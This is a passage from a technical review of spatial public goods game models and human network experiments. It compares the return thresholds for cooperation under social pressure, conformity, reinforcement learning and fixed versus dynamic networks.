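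*Adaptive and Bounded Investment Returns Promote Cooperation in Spatial Public Goods Games* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2012) studies a related model in which each group's multiplication factor r depends on how its cooperation compares with the population's, and can even be negative. Cooperators took over the population when r could range from −10 to 10 and responded strongly to this difference, but they always died out when r could range only from −4 to 4. Cooperation persisted despite some groups' very poor returns only because those groups could quickly become very productive.

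None of these models sustains cooperation when returns are near zero in every game, so a low-return game has to be combined with a richer one. The richer game need not be able to sustain cooperation alone, as the donation games and the two-layer networks show, but the difference between the games' returns, or their average, has to be large enough.

### Social pressure without any return

Korman and Vacus set the return on contributions to zero and gave players another reason to cooperate, which is to avoid pressure from their neighbours. Besides cooperating or defecting, players can be hypocrites, who appear to cooperate but contribute very little. Cooperators and hypocrites both put pressure on neighbours who defect or are hypocrites, but not on cooperators.

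Cooperation costs 1. Hypocrisy costs a small amount E, plus a penalty h for each neighbour who does not defect. Defection costs only a penalty d for each neighbour who does not defect. In every round, all players choose the lowest-cost behaviour, given what their neighbours have just done. The table shows the costs for one of the simulations, which used a square lattice with E = 0.1, h = 0.23 and d = 0.45.

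| Neighbours who do not defect | Defection | Hypocrisy | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 1.02 | 1 |

A defector with one non-defecting neighbour becomes a hypocrite. It then pressures its own neighbours into switching too, so hypocrisy spreads. Once all four of a player's neighbours apply pressure, the player is slightly better off cooperating than being a hypocrite. Without the option of hypocrisy, a defector would need three cooperating neighbours before cooperation became its best choice, and the simulated population kept defecting.

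The pressure on hypocrites must be intermediate. If every player has k neighbours, the condition is

(1 − E)/k < h < d − E.

In the example, h must lie between 0.225 and 0.35. Below this range, players become hypocrites but don't go on to cooperate. Above it, a defector with one non-defecting neighbour has no reason to become a hypocrite.

Korman and Vacus proved that the population then reaches full cooperation and stays there, with a probability that approaches 1 as the population grows. The main theorem assumes a fixed, connected network where everyone has the same number of neighbours. A more general version lets the number of neighbours vary, with k as the smallest. Reaching full cooperation takes at most 3D + 1 rounds, where D is the network's diameter, the longest distance between any two players.

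The simulations started with 99% of players defecting, 0.5% hypocrites and 0.5% cooperating. On most networks covered by the theorem, a single non-defector at the start is enough. The exceptions are bipartite networks, where players form two sets and every link joins one set to the other. The simulated 50 × 50 lattice is bipartite because its players alternate like the squares of a chessboard. If only one set contains non-defectors at the start, non-defection moves back and forth between the sets indefinitely. With 1% non-defectors placed at random on that lattice, one set would have none in only about one of every 140,000 starts. This failure is much more likely on some irregular bipartite networks where one set is very small.

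The result also depends on players always choosing the cheapest behaviour. When they chose at random 5% of the time, the simulations usually ended with a mixture of behaviours.

The main model assumes that applying pressure costs nothing overall, because it improves a player's social standing. A second version drops this assumption and lets players decide separately whether to contribute and whether to punish. Full cooperation then follows if punishing costs less than the penalty from one neighbour for failing to punish, and contributing costs less than the combined penalties from k neighbours for failing to contribute.

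Social pressure removes the original dilemma by making free riding worse for a player than contributing, but it does not necessarily make players better off. Within the model, each player loses 1 under full cooperation and nothing under full defection. Korman and Vacus have in mind large public goods, such as a healthy environment, where a contribution may be worth a great deal to society but almost nothing to the contributor. If a contribution were worth less in total than the contributor gives up, the same pressure would produce full cooperation just as reliably and leave everyone worse off.

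### The results in common units

The table compares the lowest values discussed above with the ordinary game on a square lattice. Where two values appear, they are for the poorer and the richer game. Of these changes, only social pressure starts from almost universal defection, and it works by penalizing free riding.

| Change to the game | r | r/G | Cooperators at the start | Outcome | Does free riding still pay? |
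|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.74 | 0.75 | 50% | Some survive | Yes |
| Critical mass of one | No lower than 1.67 | No lower than 0.33 | 50% | Small or moderate share survives | Only if someone else contributes |
| Most cautious conditional cooperators | 1.05 | 0.21 | 50% | Full cooperation | Not among these cooperators |
| Success-driven sharing | 0.85 | 0.17 | 50% | Some survive | Yes |
| Ten identical layers | 2.35 | 0.47 | 50% in each layer | Some survive | Yes |
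| Two layers with different returns | 2.75 and 3.75 | 0.55 and 0.75 | 50% in each layer | Some survive in the system | Yes |
| Switching games, groups of three | 2.40 and 2.67 | 0.80 and 0.89 | 50% | Cooperation survives | Within a single round |
| Social pressure | Not specified | 0 | 0.5%, plus 0.5% hypocrites | Full cooperation | Not under enough pressure |

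## How players revise their choices, in models and in experiments

Nearly every threshold so far assumes that players copy neighbours who earn more, and the lowest thresholds depend most on this assumption. On the star with 99 leaves where each player splits one unit among its pots, selection favours cooperation at r = 0.5 because leaves that stop contributing can compare themselves only with the rich hub, so they tend to start again. A leaf that remembered its own earlier payoff would have no reason to start again, since stopping raises its payoff by 0.87.

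### Following the majority

Javarone, Antonioni and Caravelli (2016), in *Conformity-Driven Agents Support Ordered Phases in the Spatial Public Goods Game*, placed 10,000 players of two kinds on a square lattice. Some used pairwise comparison with the usual noise of K = 0.5. The others were conformists, who ignored payoffs and adopted the majority strategy among their neighbours with a probability equal to the share of neighbours using it. Half of the players started as cooperators, and r ranged from 3 to 6.

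Conformists narrowed the range of r in which cooperators and defectors coexist, mostly by lowering its upper limit. When conformists made up 80% of the population, cooperators took over at r = 4 instead of 5.49. This is probably because conformity removes the lone, high-earning defectors that otherwise survive on a lattice. A conformist in the same position has four cooperating neighbors, so it switches to cooperation.

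Conformity could also hurt cooperators. At r = 3.75, where a few of them survive in the ordinary game, defectors took over when conformists made up 20% to 70% of the population. At r = 5.25, where conformity otherwise helped cooperators, defectors won some runs once the share of conformists reached about 93%.

If every player is a conformist, who copies the majority of their neighbours, r has no effect. The rule is the same for cooperation and defection, so each is equally likely to win from a half-and-half start. From any other start, the larger side has the advantage. If 1% of the players on a square lattice cooperate, at random places, more than 99.9% of these cooperators have mostly defecting neighbours. Only about one defector in 250,000 has mostly cooperating neighbours, since that requires at least three of the four to cooperate. Cooperation therefore disappears almost at once. It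 would do better if players copied neighbours at random, because it would then have a 1% chance of taking over.

Players may also follow the majority only when payoffs give them little guidance. In Javarone and Singh (2023), *Strategy Revision Phase with Payoff Threshold in the Public Goods Game*, players on the same kind of lattice ignored small payoff differences. One version set the cutoff at the average difference in the ordinary game, which was 1.83 at r = 4.25. Players who flipped a coin when the difference was below the cutoff cooperated less than in the ordinary game unless r was close to 5 or higher. Players who followed the majority in those cases cooperated more than the coin-flippers. These simulations also started with half cooperators, and r was never below 3.7.

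### Conformity on unequal networks

Manfredi and colleagues gave every player both motives. When a player considers copying a neighbour, the probability is

w × (payoff term) + (1 − w) × (share of the player's neighbourhood that uses the neighbour's strategy).

The payoff term is zero unless the neighbour earns more. The neighbourhood includes the player itself. The weight w varies between players, with an average of 0.91, 0.5 or 0.09 in the three versions of the model. The networks had 1,000 players, half of whom started as cooperators, and players had four neighbours on average. The table gives the outcomes for whole values of r from 1 to 5.

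| Network | Payoffs only | Equal weights on average | Mostly conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring with four neighbours each | Full defection up to r = 2, mostly cooperation from r = 4 | Full defection up to r = 2, full cooperation from r = 4 | Full defection up to r = 2, full cooperation from r = 3 |
| The same ring with 5% of links rewired | Mostly defection at r = 3, mostly cooperation from r = 4 | Full defection at r = 3, full cooperation from r = 4 | The same, with rare exceptions |
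| Scale-free | Full defection up to r = 2, full cooperation from r = 4 | Much less cooperation at r = 3, no loss only at r = 5 | Full cooperation in about half of runs from r = 3, and in some at r = 2 or below |

Conformity again turns the last defectors on the ring into cooperators, but on the scale-free network it makes cooperating hubs less stable. A cooperating hub with a high payoff would rarely copy a poorer neighbour if only payoffs counted, but with conformity it can switch to defection when most of its neighbours defect.

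The scale-free network is also one of the few cases where cooperators sometimes took over completely at r = 2 or below. In this version, payoffs had an average weight of only 0.09, and if they had no influence at all, cooperators who started as half the population would win about half of the runs at any r. The takeovers therefore don't show that the network made cooperation more advantageous at low returns.

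The same rule would make it very hard for cooperation to spread from a single player. Suppose payoffs don't affect choices and everyone has four neighbours. A lone cooperator switches to defection with probability 0.8 per round, because four of the five players in its neighbourhood defect. Each neighbour looks at the cooperator with probability 1/4 and then copies it with probability 1/5, so on average only 0.2 neighbours per round start cooperating. With random copying, the expected gain and loss would be equal.

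### Learning from one's own payoffs

A player can also learn without knowing what anyone else earns. In aspiration models, such as Pichler and Shapiro's, players are more likely to switch strategies if their payoff falls short of the payoff they aspire to. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* shows that under weak selection, the network has no influence on which of two strategies does better in these models. Cooperation usually does not evolve in the prisoner's dilemma, but it can if players aspire to more when defecting than when cooperating, because defectors are then harder to satisfy.

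The network no longer matters because it helps cooperators only by making neighbours alike, which happens when players copy each other but not when they switch almost at random. With nearly random switching in the public-goods game, a cooperator would have no more cooperating co-players than a defector, so only the return on its own contributions would matter. On a regular graph, the threshold would be r = G. On any network it would be at least 2, since no player gains from its own contributions at a lower r. The thresholds close to 1 on joined stars and close to zero on large single stars would therefore disappear.

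Learners with a memory can do better, because they can respond to what others did before. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation in Public Goods Games*, studied Q-learning, in which each player keeps a table of how valuable each action has proved in each situation. Here a situation consists of the player's own last action in a group and the number of other members who contributed, from zero to four. After a round in the group it hosts, the player updates the value Q of the action it took:

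new Q = (1 − a) × old Q + a × (payoff + γ × best Q in the next situation).

The learning rate a was 0.1, and γ, the weight on future payoffs, was 0.9. Players took the action with the higher value, except 1% of the time, when they chose at random. They played in groups of five on a square lattice and could contribute to one group while defecting in another.

Cooperation rose abruptly at r/G = 0.534 (r = 2.67), below which there was almost none, and again at about 0.803 (r = 4.0). Between these values, frequent contributors alternated with infrequent ones in a chessboard pattern. The paper reports a threshold of 0.96 for imitation, but that version included random mutation. Lattice simulations of imitation usually give about 0.75, so the advantage of learning may be smaller than it looks.

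Turn-taking explains the first jump. Suppose that nobody in a group contributes until one player happens to do so. Another member can ignore this or contribute in the next round. If the two take turns from then on, each pays 1 every other round and receives r/G in every round. For the player whose turn comes first, this is better than returning to no contributions if

r/G − 1 + γ × r/G > 0,

or r/G > 1/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.9 the threshold is 0.526, and allowing for the random choices raises it to 0.531, close to the simulated value. Even for very patient players, r/G must exceed one half, so groups of five need an r above 2.5.

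Meylahn's *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in the All-or-Nothing Public Goods game* (2025) models another kind of learning, in which players learn how far they can trust others. A defector keeps its stake of 1, while a contributor receives a reward if everyone else in the group contributes too, and nothing otherwise. The reward differs between players and rounds, and players see their own before choosing. A player who believes that each other member contributes with probability x expects contributing in a group of G to return x^(G − 1) times the reward, and contributes if this is at least 1. After each game, x moves 30% of the way towards the share of the others who contributed.

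Meylahn proved that on any connected network, the population eventually settles into everyone contributing or nobody contributing. In simulations of 50 players on a ring, everyone ended up contributing in every run with groups of three, in 51% of 500 runs with groups of five, and in no runs with groups of seven or nine.

Larger groups are at a disadvantage because a single defector ruins the project. With the rewards used in the simulations, players who expect 80% of others to contribute will contribute 89% of the time in groups of three, but only 64% in groups of nine. As players gain experience, they therefore come to trust each other more in the small groups and less in the large ones.

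The same happened in less regular networks, where players had random positions in a square and were linked to everyone within a set distance. At the shortest distance, 48% of runs ended in full contribution and none in full defection. At the longest, 99.4% ended in full defection. In runs that had reached neither outcome after ten million rounds, trust was high where links were sparse and low where they were dense.

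Neither learning model sustains cooperation at a low r. Meylahn's rewards always exceed the stake, and the median reward is 16 times the stake. A player in a fully contributing group would therefore lose by stopping, so the difficulty is establishing trust rather than preventing free riding.

### Experiments with people on fixed networks

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, recruited people through the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each run, 24 people played ten rounds on one of five networks. Everyone had five neighbours, but the networks ranged from four separate groups of six to a random regular graph. Each round, players received ten points each and chose how many to contribute. Each contributed point gave 0.4 points each to the contributor and the five neighbours, so r was 2.4 and r/G was 0.4.

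In 23 runs, Suri and Watts found that contributions declined over the ten rounds in much the same way on all five networks, with no significant difference between networks in any round. They did not compare the networks with randomly changing groups, so the result doesn't show whether playing on a fixed network raises contributions.

Suri and Watts then added four computer-controlled players who either always contributed everything or always contributed nothing. People contributed more with a generous neighbour and less with a selfish one, but neither effect was consistently larger on networks with more triangles. They conclude that people do respond to their neighbours, and that triangles reinforce low contributions as well as high ones.

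In a third series of 20 runs, the four computer-controlled players all contributed everything and formed two linked pairs. People linked to two of them contributed less than people linked to only one in the earlier runs, apparently because they were more tempted to free ride. People two steps away contributed slightly less than they did when there were no computer-controlled players. Small clusters of committed cooperators raised contributions among their direct neighbors but not farther away, unlike the migrants in Miller and Knowles's simulations.

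In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) ran an experiment with 169 students arranged on a lattice of 13 rows of 13. Each student played a prisoner's dilemma with eight neighbours and made one choice per round for all of them. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero. The students kept the same neighbours for 47 rounds, changed places every round for the next 60, and then stayed in place for another 58.

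Cooperation began above 50% and fell to a steady low level after about 25 rounds. It stayed near 20% while the students changed places. When they had fixed neighbours again, it rose to 32% and then returned to roughly the same level, so the fixed lattice made little lasting difference.

The students could see what their neighbours earned, so they could have copied the most successful one. More than 70% of their choices were consistent with this, but many choices match by chance when there are only two options. When Grujić and colleagues shuffled the players' positions in the data, the share of matches was not significantly different. None of the students reported copying the best neighbour. In simulations of the same lattice where everyone copied the best neighbour, cooperation ended either at zero or close to 100%, never near 20%.

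Most students behaved more like conditional cooperators, but their choices also depended on what they had just done. After cooperating, they were more likely to cooperate again if many neighbours had cooperated, but after defecting they were unlikely to cooperate whatever their neighbours had done. Grujić and colleagues call this "moody" conditional cooperation. In the first part, 125 of the 169 students behaved this way, and in the last part 91 did. Most of the others nearly always defected.

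Other experiments also found less cooperation than imitation models predict. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) analysed one with 400 players on fixed and changing lattices. In the experiment in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015), people could move around a grid with empty places. Cooperators formed clusters, but these dissolved within a few rounds because those at the edge stopped tolerating exploitation. A simulated cooperator at the edge can keep cooperating because it earns more than the defector opposite, but a person may care more about being cheated than about that advantage.

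### When a fixed network did help

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) argued in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* that earlier experiments had used the wrong payoffs. In their donation game, a cooperator paid c for each of its k neighbours, and each neighbour received b. They expected cooperation to last only if b/c > k, which is the condition for death-birth updating on large regular graphs.

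In their first experiment, which met this condition, 109 students each had two neighbours on a ring, and the benefit-to-cost ratio was 6. Over 50 rounds, cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed but declined when players changed places every round.

A second experiment, run online with 1,163 people, covered all nine combinations of 2, 4 or 6 neighbours (k) with a ratio (b/c) of 2, 4 or 6. Cooperation stabilised and cooperators formed clusters only in the three combinations with b/c above k, while cooperation kept declining in the other six. When players changed places every round, cooperation declined even if b/c was above k.

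For each of these games, the table gives the equivalent r in a public-goods game where players earn only from the pot they host. The condition b/c > k then becomes r > G/2.

| Experiment | Neighbours | b/c | Equivalent r | G/2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suri and Watts | 5 | 3.33 | 2.4 | 3 | No difference between networks |
| Grujić and colleagues, 169 students | 8 | 5.67 | 3.7 | 4.5 | Little difference from changing places |
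| Rand and colleagues, students | 2 | 6 | 2.25 | 1.5 | Stable cooperation |
| Rand and colleagues, online, above the threshold | 2 or 4 | 4 or 6 | 2 to 3 | 1.5 or 2.5 | Stable cooperation |
| Rand and colleagues, online, at or below it | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 | 1.5 to 3.5 | 1.5 to 3.5 | Declining cooperation |

The ratio for Grujić and colleagues' game comes from a general version of the condition that Rand and colleagues used. Rand and colleagues give a ratio of 2.67 for Suri and Watts, but counting all five neighbours gives 3.33, still below 5. They also point out that Suri and Watts did not show players what their neighbours earned, so players could not copy the highest earner.

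The evidence for the condition is moderately strong. In the student experiment, the difference between fixed and changing neighbours in the second half had a P-value of 0.039. Online, cooperation in the final round was higher above the threshold after allowing for b/c, with a P-value of 0.047. But two earlier experiments met the condition without producing stable cooperation. Rand and colleagues object that the designs of those experiments make the results hard to interpret, and that one of them ran each network only once.

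### Do the successful experiments support imitation?

People could follow the pattern b/c > k without imitating each other. Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, produced a similar pattern with players who knew only their own payoffs. Each player cooperates with a probability p, which it adjusts by comparing its last payoff with an aspiration A. The strength of the adjustment is

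s = tanh(β(payoff − A)).

If a player has just cooperated and s is positive, p rises by (1 − p)s. If s is negative, p falls by a fraction |s| of its value. After defecting, a player adjusts p in the opposite direction.

This example uses their main settings of β = 0.2 and A = 1, with a cost of 1, payoffs averaged over neighbours and p starting at 0.8. If b = 6, a cooperator among cooperators earns 5, and p rises to 0.93. If b = 2, it earns 1, which equals its aspiration level, and p does not change. If one of its two neighbours then defects, its payoff falls to 0 and p falls to 0.64. At the lower benefit, mutual cooperation therefore does not raise p to offset the drops caused by occasional defections.

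In simulations of 100 players with a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 6, players cooperated more when they kept the same two neighbours on a ring than when they changed places. This advantage disappeared when b/c was 2 and shrank as players had more neighbours. The network affects cooperation here because these players respond strongly to their payoffs, which lets clusters of cooperators form. It does not affect cooperation among aspiration learners under weak selection.

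The successful experiments support the idea that fixed neighbours help sustain cooperation when benefits are large and each player has few neighbours. They do not show that people copy higher earners, and Grujić and colleagues' data show no sign of such copying. Human experiments are therefore weak support for any threshold that depends on players copying a high-earning hub.

People also start out cooperative. More than half of Grujić and colleagues' students cooperated in the first round, and Ezaki and Masuda set the starting probability of cooperation at 80% to match several experiments. The experiments therefore show whether cooperation lasts, but give little evidence about whether it could spread from one or two cooperators in a population of defectors.

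The best result at a low return comes from an experiment in which players could change their network. In Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, cooperation remained high when players could update their links often, because they dropped defectors and linked to cooperators. Defectors could therefore lose more from broken links than they saved by defecting. The benefit-to-cost ratio was only 2, which corresponds to an r of about 1.6 with an average of 3.25 neighbours.

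None of these experiments used an r of 1 or less. On fixed networks, the lowest equivalent value was 1.5, and cooperation declined there. Directly testing the predictions for r below 1 would be impractical. On the star with 99 leaves at r = 0.5, weak selection raises a lone cooperator's chance of taking over from 1% to about 1.02%, and detecting that difference reliably would take about two million groups of 100 people. A much smaller experiment could test the assumption behind the prediction. It would put people on a star where everyone contributes at first, then observe whether the leaves keep contributing because the hub is rich or stop because they are losing money.
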